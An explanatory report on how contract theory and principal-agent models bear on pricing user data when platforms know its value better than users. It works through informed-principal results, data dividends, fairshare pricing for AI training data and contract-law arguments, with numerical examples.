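# Pricing user data when only the platform knows what it is worth: principal-agent models and who gains

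## The trade between user and platform, and the terms used to analyse it

Pricing user data is a problem in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who know different things. When someone uses a search engine, social network or chatbot, the company that runs it (the platform) records what they do. It makes money from the record by targeting advertisements, improving its products or selling the record to others. In exchange, the user gets the service, usually free, and occasionally some money. The platform has a fair idea of how much the record adds to its profit, but the user has almost none. Economists can use contract theory to work out who gains from this trade and how much of the result comes from the platform's better knowledge.

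### What changes hands

Users usually get the service itself in return for their data. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (2024) models the arrangement as a chain. A user shares data with a platform, whose service improves as it learns more about the user. The platform then offers to sell the data to an outside buyer, perhaps after adding random noise. The buyer wants to learn the user's preferences. The user takes no part in the sale but can be left worse off by what the buyer learns.

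Some deals pay users for their data in money, and others in discounts. The American Bazaar's *Verb launches marketplace letting consumers sell data to AI companies* (2026) describes a marketplace, opened in August 2026, where ordinary consumers sell data directly to the companies and AI labs of their choice. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers a discount on its AI model Muse Spark to customers who let it train new models on their traffic. According to the trade-press article *Cheaper tokens*, the regular rate is $1.25 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text for such models) going in and $4.25 per million coming out, while the discounted rates are $0.10 and $0.20. A customer who sends ten million tokens and gets one million back would therefore pay $16.75 at the regular rate and $1.20 at the discounted one, saving $15.55 by giving permission. Both versions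 run on the same weights, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a reseller's listing, so the discount does not reflect an inferior product.

The customer cannot see how much Meta expects to make from the traffic. Outsiders can compute averages. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.60 billion daily users in June, or about $17 per daily user for the quarter. But this average is a poor guide to what one more person's data adds. It measures revenue rather than profit, and it combines people whom advertisers will pay a lot to reach with people whom they will not. Meta would also earn some of that revenue from advertisements that used no personal data.

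Users would learn little about the worth of their data by inspecting their own records. *Dynamic Pricing for a Two-Sided Data Market Platform* (2026) points out that a single record often has little value until it is combined with others, which the user does not have. One person's data also helps a platform predict other people who resemble them, an effect *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) calls a data externality. The worth of a record therefore depends on a whole collection that only the platform holds, and on what the platform can do with it. For AI training, *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) observes that the effect of data on a buyer's performance is usually known only to the buyer, especially in a new market with no past sales to consult. Most of the models below take the extreme case, in which only the companies know the actual value, as Kudva and Aswani put it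 in *When would online platforms pay data dividends?* (2022). Real users know a little, but the effects of secrecy are easiest to see in the extreme case.

### Principals, agents and rents

The principal is the party that proposes a contract, and the agent is the party that accepts or refuses it. Here the terms only identify who makes the offer, although in everyday economics they suggest that the agent does work the principal cannot watch, as an employee does for an employer or a lawyer for a client. In most of these models, the platform is the principal. In Kudva and Aswani's model, for example, the platform announces a data dividend, which is a payment to users for the use of their data, and users then choose how much to share.

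The usual assumption is a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a single proposal with no haggling afterwards. Each side accepts only if that leaves it at least as well off as refusing, a condition called the participation constraint. The platform will therefore pay no more than v, its value for the data, which is the amount the data adds to its profit. The user must receive at least c, the user's cost, which is the loss from sharing the data minus the worth of the free service received in return.

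In Kudva and Aswani's model, the user's net cost of sharing data, c, is the value the user puts on the data, plus the loss a breach would cause times the chance of a breach, minus the value of the service. Suppose a user values their data at $50, faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 in a breach, and gets a service worth $35. Then c is 50 + 5 − 35, or $20. If the service were worth $60 instead, c would be −$5, and the user would share the data without any cash payment because the service would more than compensate them.

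The cost c also differs between users. In InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026), a report on Meta's discount, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests that large companies choose more expensive corporate plans to protect their data. For such a customer, c is larger than the discount.

If v is greater than c, a trade creates a surplus of v − c, and the price determines how the user and platform split it. With v at $70 and c at $20, the surplus is $50. A price of $30 gives the user $10 and the platform $40, while a price of $65 gives the user $45 and the platform $5. Both prices satisfy both participation constraints, so the constraints alone do not determine how much each side gains.

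A buyer can gain from knowing something the seller does not. Hermalin (2014), in *Uncertainty and imperfect information in markets*, works through the standard illustration on a scale from 0 to 1, converted here to dollars. A seller whose good costs nothing to supply faces a buyer who values it at anything from $0 to $100, with every figure equally likely, and only the buyer knows the figure. If the seller asks for a price p, the chance of a sale is (100 − p)/100, so expected revenue is p(100 − p)/100, which is highest at $50. A buyer who values the good at $80 pays $50 and is $30 better off. A seller who knew the buyer's figure would have charged $80, so the buyer owes the $30 to the seller's ignorance. Economists call this gain an information rent. The seller's ignorance also means that buyers with valuations below $50 go without a good that costs nothing to supply.

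The seller would not do better by asking buyers for their valuation and charging whatever they answer, because the $80 buyer would name a lower figure. A contract is incentive compatible when no party gains by acting as if its private information were different, and this one is not. Any contract that promises users a royalty, a share of what their data later earns, has the same problem if the platform reports the earnings. A flat fee, fixed in advance, avoids the problem because it needs no report.

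In the seller's problem, the uninformed side makes the offer and the informed side responds, which is the textbook arrangement. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013) note in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* that much of the theory of contract design covers only designers without private information. A data platform, by contrast, is an informed principal, because it writes the terms of service and also knows what the data is worth.

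The switch matters because an offer can now reveal something about what the principal knows. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, model the relationship as a three-stage game in which the principal proposes a contract, the agent accepts or refuses it, and, if the agent accepts, the two carry it out. Before replying, the agent can consider why the principal chose those terms. A customer who sees Meta give up $15.55 may reasonably guess that the data is worth at least that much to Meta, unless Meta is cutting prices to win business. A platform that expects this may choose its offer with users' guesses in mind. Whether those guesses change what users will accept depends on what the platform's private information is about.

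### What the secret is about

In a data deal, one side may know more than the other about three things: the value of the data to the platform, v; the harm that will come to the user once the data is in use; and the user's own dislike of sharing. Saying that platforms "know more" conflates these three, and the user is better informed about the last.

Harm and dislike both go into c, so it helps to separate them. In *Privacy for Sale*, Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) write a consumer's loss of privacy as a × ℓ, where a is how intensively a third party uses the consumer's record after buying it, for instance how hard it targets them with advertising, and ℓ is how much each unit of use hurts this particular consumer. The consumer knows ℓ, which the seller of the product does not, and can work out a, because consumers in the model understand what their record will lead the third party to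 believe about them. Actual users have less information, because these markets, as Dworczak and colleagues say, developed with limited transparency about what firms collected, where the records went and how others used them.

Harm may also come through theft or leaks. In the model in *Digital Privacy* (Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot, 2022), data improves the service, but third parties can obtain it at some expense and use it against users. The expected harm then depends on how much data the business has collected and how well it guards that data, and the business normally knows both better than its users do.

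Users can dislike revealing information even without such a chain of events. Krähmer and Strausz (2021), in *Optimal non-linear pricing with data-sensitive consumers*, study consumers with an intrinsic taste for privacy, who refuse to buy if the purchase would reveal to the seller how much they value the product. A platform can guess how common such people are but cannot easily tell who they are. Where this is the main unknown, the user has the private information and the platform makes the offer, as in the textbook problem.

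The analysis also depends on how v and c are related. Economists speak of private values when the principal's private information does not affect the agent's payoff, and of common values when it does. Maskin and Tirole studied private values in a 1990 paper and common values in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (1992). As an example of private values, suppose a chain of bakeries pays extra to reach a user because the user lives near its shops. The user's data is worth more, but the user is no worse off, so learning v would tell the user nothing about c. As an example of common values, suppose an insurer pays extra for a record because it shows that the user is a bad risk, and then raises the user's premium. The data is valuable because it is used in a way that hurts the user, so a user who learned that v was high would have reason to raise their estimate of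 c.

The classic example of how common values can prevent trade is the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the seller knows a car's quality. Hermalin gives a version on a scale from 0 to 1, converted here to dollars. The car is worth between $0 and $100 to the seller, with every value equally likely, and half as much again to the buyer, so every car should be sold. But a seller who asks $60 must value the car at $60 or less. That averages $30, which makes the car worth $45 to the buyer on average, so the buyer refuses. The same happens at every other price, because the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of the asking price to the buyer, and no cars sell. Trade fails only because the seller's private information also bears on what the car is worth to the buyer. Buyers who knew their own valuation would not care about the seller's.

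### A running example

This report compares the theories using one numerical example. A platform wants one user's data. Its value to the platform, v, is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The platform knows v exactly, but the user knows only the range. The user's cost of sharing the data, c, is $20 after deducting the value of the free service, and both sides know it. The example starts with private values, meaning that c stays at $20 whatever v is. Each side wants the largest average gain, regardless of risk.

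Treating c as fixed and known to both sides simplifies the analysis and means that any loss comes from the platform's private information or from how the two sides bargain. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* shows that when buyers and sellers both have private information, no scheme can guarantee voluntary participation, truthful reporting, no outside subsidy and every worthwhile trade all at once. If c were private too, some loss would therefore be built in before the platform's role was considered.

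How much is there to divide? A trade is worth making only if v is above $20, which happens four times in five. In those cases v averages $60, halfway between $20 and $100, so the surplus averages $40. The expected surplus is

0.8 × ($60 − $20) = $32.

This is the integral of (v − 20)/100 from v = 20 to v = 100, which equals 80²/200 = 32. Subtracting $20 from the average v of $50 gives $30, which is too low because it includes trades that should not happen. One time in five, v is below $20 and trading would lose $10 on average, which reduces the overall average by $2.

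The $32 is the most the user and the platform can gain between them, and they gain it only if every worthwhile trade goes ahead and no wasteful one does. A contract that misses some good trades leaves less to share. This report examines who gets the $32 and whether the platform's private knowledge of the data's value decides that.

There are four possible answers. The first is that secrecy lowers pay because users who cannot see v do not know how much to ask for. The second is that the price depends on who has the right to make the offer, so a platform that can say "take it or leave it" would pay the same $20 even if v were public. The third is that the secret includes information about the user's own harm, as in the insurer's case, so users who do not know v do not know their own c either. The fourth is that other people's data makes each record cheap even without secrets. *Information and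 Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example in which a platform can buy the data of two sufficiently similar people for less in total than it would pay for the data of only one.

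## The view that secrecy about value keeps users' pay low

According to the first view, users receive little because they cannot see v. An offer of $25 for a record is generous if v is $30 and poor if v is $95, but the user cannot tell which it is. Nor can the user tell which of two platforms has more to gain from the record and so might pay more. Users who wanted to bargain together would struggle to agree on what price to hold out for, or whether holding out was worth the trouble. When US senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2019 to make platforms disclose how they profit from data, he complained that a lack of transparency had made it "impossible for users to know what they're giving up" or what their data is "worth to the platform" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2019).

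### From information markets to data dividends

The view is older than social media. Kenneth Laudon, an information-systems professor at New York University, argued in the 1990s that people should own the information about themselves and be free to sell it. *Markets and privacy* (Laudon, 1996) presented this argument to computer scientists, and an earlier draft, *Markets and Privacy* (Laudon, 1993), describes how the market would work. A company could keep using data for its original purpose. To pass the data to anyone else, it would have to sell it through a national information market, in baskets covering perhaps a thousand people each. For example, a credit card company could use a customer's history to approve purchases, but a credit bureau would have to buy that history on the market.

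Each participant would have an account and receive a share of the price, with a fixed minimum, whenever their information was sold. People could ask for more than the minimum or refuse to sell. Most would not have time for this, so Laudon expected agents called information fiduciaries to take deposits of information, as banks take deposits of money, and sell it for a fee. A clearinghouse would let people trace how a company had obtained their details.

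Laudon (1997), in *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy*, contrasts the existing trade in personal information with the market for cars, where sellers know where to trade and can find out about quality. People whose records were for sale had no such knowledge, and even researchers did not know how brokers set prices. A basket of records may be worth more to a buyer than the income it brings in directly, because the records can help the buyer learn more about the same people later. A seller who knew only about the direct income would ask too little.

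Laudon, however, blames the low price on unequal power as well as unequal information, and traces both to the law, which gave ownership of the data to whoever collected it. The proposed market would also help sellers even if they did not know v, because platforms would bid against each other. If two platforms value a record at $70 and $60, the price rises until the second drops out at $60. A seller with only one interested buyer would not get this help. Laudon did not expect the market to make people rich, and thought the offers would probably be too low to attract many sellers. He expected the main benefit to be that companies would use personal information less once they had to pay for it.

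The idea of paying users reached mainstream politics in February 2019, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a data dividend. Fox Business' *Google, Facebook may face 'data dividend' in California* quoted him as saying that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data". He argued that the data had value and belonged to the users, which is closer to Laudon's point about ownership than to Warner's about secrecy. KQED reported that Newsom did not say whether the dividend would be a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else. EFF, a digital-rights group, wanted it to take the form of stronger privacy law. State senator Bob Hertzberg, who co-wrote California's privacy act, told Techwire that Newsom was trying to start a conversation and that the legislature might need a few years.

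The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry* (2024) reports that nothing came of it. Meanwhile, some legislators had spent two years on bills to make Google and other large companies pay news outlets, which are a much smaller and better organised group of sellers than the state's internet users.

### The fairshare model for AI training data

The argument has since moved to the data that developers use to train language models. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, observe that the people who provide this data often go uncredited, and work on methods for estimating what each piece contributes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, design a market around such estimates. The sellers in this market are mostly annotators, who write or label training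 examples, often for low wages.

The marketplace operator or a trusted third party first scores each dataset's worth to a particular buyer by how much it would improve that buyer's model. Everyone, including the sellers, sees the scores. Each seller then names a price, and each buyer picks the collection of datasets within its budget that leaves it best off after paying. The seller is therefore the principal in this market, unlike a user who receives terms of service from a platform.

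To set a price, the seller works out the most that each buyer would pay, which is the smaller of what the dataset adds to the buyer's gains and what the buyer has left to spend. Suppose a dataset is worth $80 to each of two buyers, but one has only $50 left. The seller can sell the same data to both, so it charges $50 and earns $100, since a price of $80 would bring in only $80. The best price always equals some buyer's maximum. At $60, for example, the seller would lose the poorer buyer and earn less than it could from the richer one. Zhang and colleagues call this best price the fairshare price.

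To explain why a buyer would put up with this instead of paying less, Zhang and colleagues consider one buyer and one seller who can trade repeatedly. Whenever the buyer pays less than the fairshare price, the seller may leave for good, and lower prices make this more likely. In the simulations, the chance of staying equals the price paid divided by the fairshare price. A seller paid half the fairshare price therefore has a one-in-two chance of staying for another round, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying for ten.

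In one simulation, the data is worth 2 units per round to a buyer who has 1 unit to spend, so the fairshare price is 1. The buyer cares slightly less about the future, counting each round's gains at 95% of the previous round's. Paying the full price gives the buyer 1 unit per round, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Paying half gives 1.5 in the first round, but the seller will probably leave soon, and the expected total is

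1.5/(1 − 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 2.9.

Underpaying is ahead by 2.21 to 1.95 after two rounds but behind after three. The simulated buyer starts with a low price and settles on the full price by the fifth round.

This result depends on the buyer's tight budget. With 2 units to spend, the buyer would face a fairshare price of 2, the data's full worth, and would gain nothing however long the seller stayed. Taking the data once for free and losing the seller would be better, with a gain of 2. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the buyer cares enough about the future. But when the fairshare price equals the data's full worth, only a buyer who cares about the future as much as the present meets that assumption. A large platform buying one user's record is not short of money, so this is the case that matters for most users. (A rich buyer may still gain if sellers set their prices with poorer buyers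 in mind: the one who pays $50 for the $80 dataset keeps $30.)

In the larger experiment, two buyers, one with a high budget and one with a low one, share a market with ten sellers for 100 rounds. Each seller brings 300 new training examples per round. The buyers use the data to train small open models (roughly 0.4 to 1 billion parameters) to answer questions in mathematics, medicine and physical reasoning. Zhang and colleagues compare the fairshare price with half that price, a random fraction of it, and a flat price equal to 10% of the data's average worth. Sellers earn most at the fairshare price. The flat price benefits buyers at first, but sellers leave until even the high-budget buyer cannot get enough data. That buyer does best in the long run by paying the fairshare price, while the low-budget buyer has to accept smaller gains early on.

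In the experiment, sellers leave because of the rule about staying, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly for its simplicity. The experiment can therefore estimate how much buyers would lose if sellers left, but not whether real annotators would leave. Platform users may be less likely to leave than annotators, since they would often have to give up the service as well. The rule also ignores sellers' costs, so an annotator who gets 90% of the fairshare price may quit even if that payment is far more than the work cost them.

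All the simulated markets publish the scores, so the experiment tests the effect of high and low prices but not of secrecy. It does suggest how secrecy could matter, though. Sellers in the model leave because they know they are getting less than the fairshare price. If the scores were secret, a seller paid half that price might not realise it and might stay, so the buyer could go on underpaying.

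Publishing v would also require someone to measure it. In another test, buyers purchased 2,000 or 4,000 examples using different scoring methods. Those who used a real method generally got better models than those who scored at random or gave every example the same score. The method that offered the best value for money estimates how much an example helps the model learn. Zhang and colleagues checked its rankings by training the model for one step on each example and measuring the change, which is more direct but takes more computation. The correlation was 0.54 for mathematics and 0.42 for physical reasoning, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So even a developer with full access to the model has only a rough idea of what an example is worth. A good estimate of v would still leave c unknown, and *From Fairness to Truthfulness* shows that payments based on common scoring methods do not lead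 data owners to report their true costs.

### The argument in contract law

Some lawyers argue that users' ignorance justifies special contract rules for data. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler (2019), in *Contracting for Personal Data*, call this the information barrier theory. Users can seldom see what data a company collects, and they can almost never trace it once the company has passed it on. They may misjudge how much the data could harm them, or give too much weight to an immediate benefit over a possible later harm. Users of the pregnancy app Ovia, for instance, recorded intimate details of their health without knowing that some of their employers had paid for access to aggregated data from the app.

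Ordinary contract law assumes that people can look after their own interests, which is hard to do without this information. Supporters of the theory would therefore limit how companies can use or resell data, even if the contract doesn't mention it, and bind later buyers to the same limits. They would also let users withdraw from the contract, sue as a group and collect more than their provable losses. The extra damages matter because breaches are hard to detect. If users discover one breach in ten, ordinary damages give a company reason to spend only a tenth of the expected harm on preventing breaches.

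Opponents think users are less helpless than this view implies. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler point out that people can install software that blocks tracking, that phones now ask permission before an app collects data, and that consumers can learn from the terms better-informed customers get. People can also make good trades without knowing everything about them. Supporters of the view reply that none of this lets users see what happens to their data after a resale, and that misunderstandings can persist even after explicit disclosure.

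Users may also care less about privacy than they tell researchers. In one experiment that Davis and Marotta-Wurgler cite, more than half of the participants refused to give up privacy for an extra $2, but the overwhelming majority would not pay $2 to get more of it. A supporter could answer that choices are poor evidence of preferences when people do not understand the consequences. That is fair, but it does not explain why the same people would value privacy so differently depending on whether they were offered $2 or asked to pay it.

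The rules would also have drawbacks. A limit on resale could prevent a valuable use nobody had foreseen, and later buyers would have to investigate where their data came from. Opponents add that regulators and the fear of a bad reputation may deter companies from misusing data without private lawsuits. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom Davis and Marotta-Wurgler quote, doubts that reputation is much of a deterrent, because consumers cannot judge how a company treats their data even after the purchase.

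Davis and Marotta-Wurgler looked for signs of exploitation in the privacy policies of 194 companies in seven markets between 2014 and 2018. If companies took advantage of ignorance, consumers should get worse terms than professionals and large firms. They could make this comparison only in cloud computing, where they found no significant difference. But terms covered by the EU's 2018 data protection law became more protective on average, while terms it did not cover became less protective. Companies may have been weakening protection wherever the law allowed it, or the new rules may have displaced older American ones. The study does not settle whether ordinary contract law protects consumers well enough, and it measures privacy terms rather than pay.

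The legal argument is also mainly about c. Suppose sharing costs a user $20, but the user believes it costs $5 and accepts $10. The user loses $10 and would have refused if they had known the true cost. Telling them that the platform values the data at $70 would not correct the mistake, unless v also indicated how much sharing would harm them.

### What knowing v would have to change

Suppose the user knows that c is $20, and the platform, for which v is $70, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $21. The user accepts and is $1 better off. If the user had known v, they might have resented the offer, but refusing it would still have left them $1 worse off than accepting. Secrecy therefore keeps pay low only if knowing v would change which offers users can refuse or how much they can demand.

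Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF opposed Warner's bill. In *Warner-Hawley Bill Gets "Paying" With Data Wrong* (2019), he describes its premise as the idea that consumers who knew the value of their data would get "sticker shock" and stop sharing it. If enough users would turn down $21 because they knew the platform was keeping $49, the platform would have to offer more. Those users would have to be willing to give up a gain, as the sellers in the fairshare model are when they reject prices above their costs. Knowing v could also help users refuse as a group, since they would know how much the platform stood to lose without them. An experiment by Collis and others, discussed later, tests whether people ask for more when they learn what their data earns.

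Users could demand more if they could name a price. A user who knew that v was $70 could then ask for almost all of it, while one who did not know might ask for too much and lose the sale, or ask for too little. Sellers in the fairshare model have both the information and the right to name a price. A rule that made platforms disclose v would give users only the information, and they could still only accept or decline the terms of service.

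## When the platform makes the offer, its secret need not change the price

In the running example, the user will accept any payment that covers their cost of $20. A platform that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer therefore offers $20 when v is higher than that and makes no offer when v is lower. (At exactly $20 the user might go either way, but an extra cent would settle it.) Trade happens exactly when the data is worth more to the platform than it costs the user, so the two sides together gain the full $32 on average. The platform gets all of this gain, because the $20 payment only covers the user's cost.

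Suppose a new law makes the platform publish v, which turns out to be $70. The user still chooses between $20 and nothing, so the platform has no reason to offer more. Even without the law, the user could infer from the offer that v is at least $20, because a platform with a lower v would not have made it. This raises the user's estimate of v from $50 to $60, but their answer stays the same because v has no effect on c.

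Secrecy does not help the platform pay less than $20 either. Whatever its v, a platform can gain almost v − 20 by offering slightly more than $20, so it would never accept a smaller gain. These gains average $32, which is the entire surplus from the trade. The platform could average more only if the user lost money on average, and then the user would refuse.

This result requires the platform to commit to its offer. A user who expected a better one to follow might refuse the first, and would then want to know v to judge how long to hold out. A company that writes one set of terms for millions of people is unlikely to haggle with any one of them, so the assumption is reasonable for most platforms. The result also depends on the platform, not the user, setting the price.

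### When users' costs differ

The platform pays everyone $20 in this example because it knows c. Suppose instead that only the user knows c, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. The user then accepts an offer of p with probability p/40, so the platform's expected gain is (v − p) × p/40. This is highest when p is half of v, though the platform never offers more than $40 because every user would accept $40. A platform with v at $70 offers $35, and one with v at $30 offers $15.

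Pay now depends on v, but still not on whether v is secret. The user accepts any offer that covers c, whatever they believe about the platform, so the platform would make the same offers if v were public. A platform with v at $30 offers $15 and loses every user whose cost is between $15 and $30, even though both sides could have gained from a trade. Publishing v would not prevent these losses, because they occur when the platform doesn't know c.

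Mylovanov and Tröger (2008), in *Optimal Auction Design and Irrelevance of Private Information*, prove a general version of this for a seller who privately knows what it would cost to part with a good. If the seller faces one buyer and can post a fixed price, it earns the same in every equilibrium as it would if the buyer knew that cost. The seller can always choose the fixed price, and the buyer's response to it does not depend on beliefs about the seller. With several buyers, the best auction for a publicly known cost is still an equilibrium, but they could not show that the seller earns the same in every equilibrium. They credit Tan (1996) with a similar result for procurement, where the informed party is a buyer, as a data platform is.

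### How a principal can gain from secrecy

Maskin and Tirole reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in their 1990 paper on private values. They found that the principal almost always does strictly better when the agent does not know the principal's information. The gain comes from the last of their game's three stages, when the contract is carried out, because the contract can leave the principal some choices to make at that point. Platforms with different values of v, which economists call different types of principal, can therefore all propose the same contract and reveal their type only after the user has signed.

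A user who does not know the platform's type will sign if the contract is good enough on average across the possible types. One type can then pay less than it would have to pay if the user knew its type, as long as another type pays more. Maskin and Tirole call this leeway slack, and describe the types as traders who exchange it in an imaginary market. Only one platform actually exists, but it would want to propose a contract that makes every type better off, whatever its v.

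The types need two kinds of slack to exchange, because if there were only one, any type that gained some would do so at another's expense. In the running example, the user's participation constraint is the only one. Now suppose half of users have a low cost and half a high cost, the platform cannot tell them apart, and it buys more data from the low-cost users. The contract must satisfy two constraints:

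- High-cost users must be willing to take part. Relaxing this participation constraint by $1 lets the platform pay every user $1 less. Low-cost users have to accept the cut too, because pretending to have a high cost has become $1 less attractive.
- Low-cost users must not gain by pretending to have a high cost. Relaxing this incentive constraint by $1 saves $1 on low-cost users only, or 50 cents per user on average.

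A platform that cares only about average profit is therefore willing to exchange $1 of incentive slack for 50 cents of participation slack, whatever its v. Every type values the two at the same rate, so none can gain from an exchange.

Risk aversion can change the rate. A platform that makes very little from high-cost users, and would struggle to absorb a bad result, cares most about saving money on them. It might value $1 of incentive slack at only 30 cents of participation slack. If another, equally likely type of platform still values it at 50 cents, the two can exchange at 40 cents and each be 10 cents better off. The user's constraints still hold on average. *Informed Principal with Correlation* (Cella, 2006) describes this as the types sharing risk, and notes that the gain disappears if the principal is risk-neutral. A large platform has little reason to worry about risk on a single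 user's record, so risk sharing is a weak explanation of low pay on the largest services.

Cella also finds a way for a risk-neutral principal to gain from secrecy. Suppose platforms with a high v tend to attract users with low costs. Each user's own cost is then a clue to the platform's type, so low-cost and high-cost users expect different things from the same contract. The platform can set payments that exploit this difference. In Cella's model, secrecy lowers the agent's pay without changing how much the agent supplies, even though the agent knows their own cost. This cannot happen in the running example, where c is $20 whatever v is.

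### What "no distortion" means

An informed principal might also lose from secrecy. A platform might avoid an otherwise profitable offer because of what users would infer from it, or waste money trying to look like a different type. Mylovanov and Tröger (2014) show that this need not happen when values are private, the parties' private information is independent, and payoffs are linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone in every situation. There is then an equilibrium, which they summarise as "no distortion", in which every type of principal proposes the contract that the principal would have chosen before learning its type.

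In the running example, a platform that had to write its contract before learning v would ask for the right to buy the data later for $20. It would buy whenever v turned out to be above $20, and would gain $32 on average. A platform that waits until it knows v to make its offer does equally well.

The result rules out losses from signalling, but the agent may still be worse off than if the information were public. Mylovanov and Tröger's 2008 paper has a simple example, given here in dollars. A seller has one unit of a good or three, with equal probability. Each unit is worth $1 to a buyer who has only $2 to spend. If the buyer knows the stock, the seller can charge $1 for one unit or $2 for three, and the buyer gains $1 in the second case. If the stock is secret, the seller can charge $2 for whatever it has. The buyer accepts, since the average stock is two units, but no longer expects to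 gain anything.

Mylovanov and Tröger need a further condition, called monotonicity, to show that secrecy makes no difference at all. Applied to users selling their own data, it requires that no outcome leaves a user with a higher cost better off than a user with a lower cost. This holds if the user owns all the data at the start. The user with the highest cost is then always the hardest to persuade, whatever the platform's type, and the platform gains nothing by making users sign before they know its type.

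### Jointly owned data

The condition fails when both sides own part of the asset. Mylovanov and Tröger (2009), in *Informed principal problems in generalized private values environments*, give an example with two partners who each own half of a company. With its numbers multiplied by ten, the example can describe a user and a platform who each own half of the exclusive rights to some data. Each half is worth either $10 or $20 to the user, and either $0 or $30 to the platform. Each side's two possible values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own value.

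If the platform's value for the data were public, a platform with a value of $0 could sell its half for $10, and one with a value of $30 could buy the user's half for $20. Every user would accept either offer, and the platform would gain $10 in both cases. The user would gain $5 on average, because in each case half of users would gain $10, the difference between the price and their own value for the data, and the other half would gain nothing.

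If the value is secret, the platform can propose a different contract that sets the price at $15 and lets the platform decide after signing whether to buy or sell. A user who values each half at $10 gains $5 if the platform buys and loses $5 if it sells. A user who values each half at $20 loses $5 if the platform buys and gains $5 if it sells. Both break even on average, so both are willing to sign. The platform gains $15 whether it buys or sells. Secrecy moves $5 from the user to the platform but doesn't change who ends up with the data.

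The platform's gain is spread less evenly across its possible types if one type is more common. If the platform is more likely to be a seller, the price has to be $10. A platform that sells then does no better than if its value were public, but one that buys gets the user's half for $10 instead of $20.

Mylovanov and Tröger (2014) solve the problem for a continuous range of values. The best contract has three steps. First, the agent pays a fee and provisionally receives the whole asset. The principal then decides whether to buy the asset from the agent. Finally, the principal names a price at which it will sell the asset if the principal now owns it, or buy it if the agent does.

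Suppose the platform and the user each start with half of the data, and the whole could be worth anything from $0 to $100 to either of them, with all values equally likely. A platform that values the data at $80 takes the buyout and offers to sell the data for $90. A platform that values it at $30 leaves it with the user and offers to buy it for $15. If the $80 platform's value were public, it would instead offer to buy the user's half at a rate of $40 for the whole, or sell its own half at a rate of $90. A user who valued the data between $40 and $90 would keep their half.

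Secrecy therefore leads to more trade, but not all of it is worthwhile. For example, a user who values the data at $85 loses it to the platform that values it at $80. Every type of platform gains from secrecy except the one exactly at $50, the dividing line between platforms that buy out the user and those that don't.

In these examples, joint ownership lets the platform profit from its secret, though it may sound like a protection for users. The platform needs the user to commit before learning whether the platform will buy or sell. If users could withdraw after learning this, the contract would have to be acceptable to them for each type of platform, and the platform would gain nothing from secrecy.

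### A model of data dividends

Kudva and Aswani apply the same kind of bargaining to a platform that decides whether to pay its users. The platform announces a dividend p₁ for high data sharing and p₀ for low sharing, and chooses an amount I to spend on protecting the data. Each of k identical users then picks a level of sharing.

A user who shares at the high level gains p₁ − c, where c is their net cost of sharing. At the low level, the benefits and losses from sharing shrink to a fraction α, so the user gains p₀ − αc. If b of the k users choose low sharing, the platform's profit is

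U(k, b) − B(I) × F − I − S − p₀b − p₁(k − b).

U is revenue, B(I) is the chance of a data breach, F is what a breach would cost the platform, and S is the cost of running the service. Spending more on protection makes a breach less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The platform maximises its profit, given that users choose the level of sharing that suits them best and that their participation constraint holds. Neither dividend can be negative, so the platform cannot charge for the service.

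If the platform wants high sharing, it sets p₀ to zero and pays the smallest p₁ that users will accept, which is c if c is positive and zero otherwise. Protection lowers c by making a breach less likely.

Suppose there are 100 users who each value their data at $30 and would lose $99 in a breach. A breach would cost the platform $100, and the chance of one is 1/(1 + I). If the service is worth $25 to each user, c is 5 + 99/(1 + I). Adding up the dividends, the platform's own expected loss from a breach and the spending on protection gives a total cost of

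500 + 10,000/(1 + I) + I.

This is lowest when I is $99, which makes the chance of a breach 1%. Each user then faces an expected breach loss of $0.99 and receives a dividend of $5.99.

If the service is worth $40, users gain from it without any payment as long as the risk of a breach is low enough. The platform no longer has to compensate them for that risk, so it considers only its own expected loss and minimises 100/(1 + I) + I. It spends $9 on protection, accepts a 10% chance of a breach and pays no dividend. For services of intermediate worth, the platform prefers protection to payment. If the service is worth $33, spending $9 would leave users with a net cost, c, of $6.90. Raising protection spending to $32 brings c down to exactly zero and costs the platform less than paying users would.

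| Worth of service to each user | Total spent on protection | Chance of a breach | Dividend per user | Net gain per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $99 | 1% | $5.99 | $0 |
| $33 | $32 | 3% | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $9 | 10% | $0 | $0.10 |

Users get very little of the benefit from a better service. When the service's worth rises from $25 to $40, each user is only 10 cents better off, because the dividend disappears and the expected loss from a breach rises to $9.90. The platform saves $90 on protection, while its users' expected breach losses rise by $891 in total. Kudva and Aswani argue that dividends would not always let platforms neglect security, and this example supports their claim, because a platform that has to compensate users for the risk of a breach has a good reason to reduce it.

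Revenue does not enter these calculations of the dividend. It matters only when the platform chooses between high and low sharing. Suppose that low sharing halves everything at stake for the user, so α is 0.5, and that the service is worth $25. The cheapest way to get low sharing is then to spend about $70 on protection and pay each user about $3.20. Including the platform's own expected breach loss, this costs about $391, compared with $699 for high sharing. The platform will therefore choose high sharing if it brings in at least $308 more revenue, and will pay each user $5.99 whether the extra revenue is $400 or $40,000.

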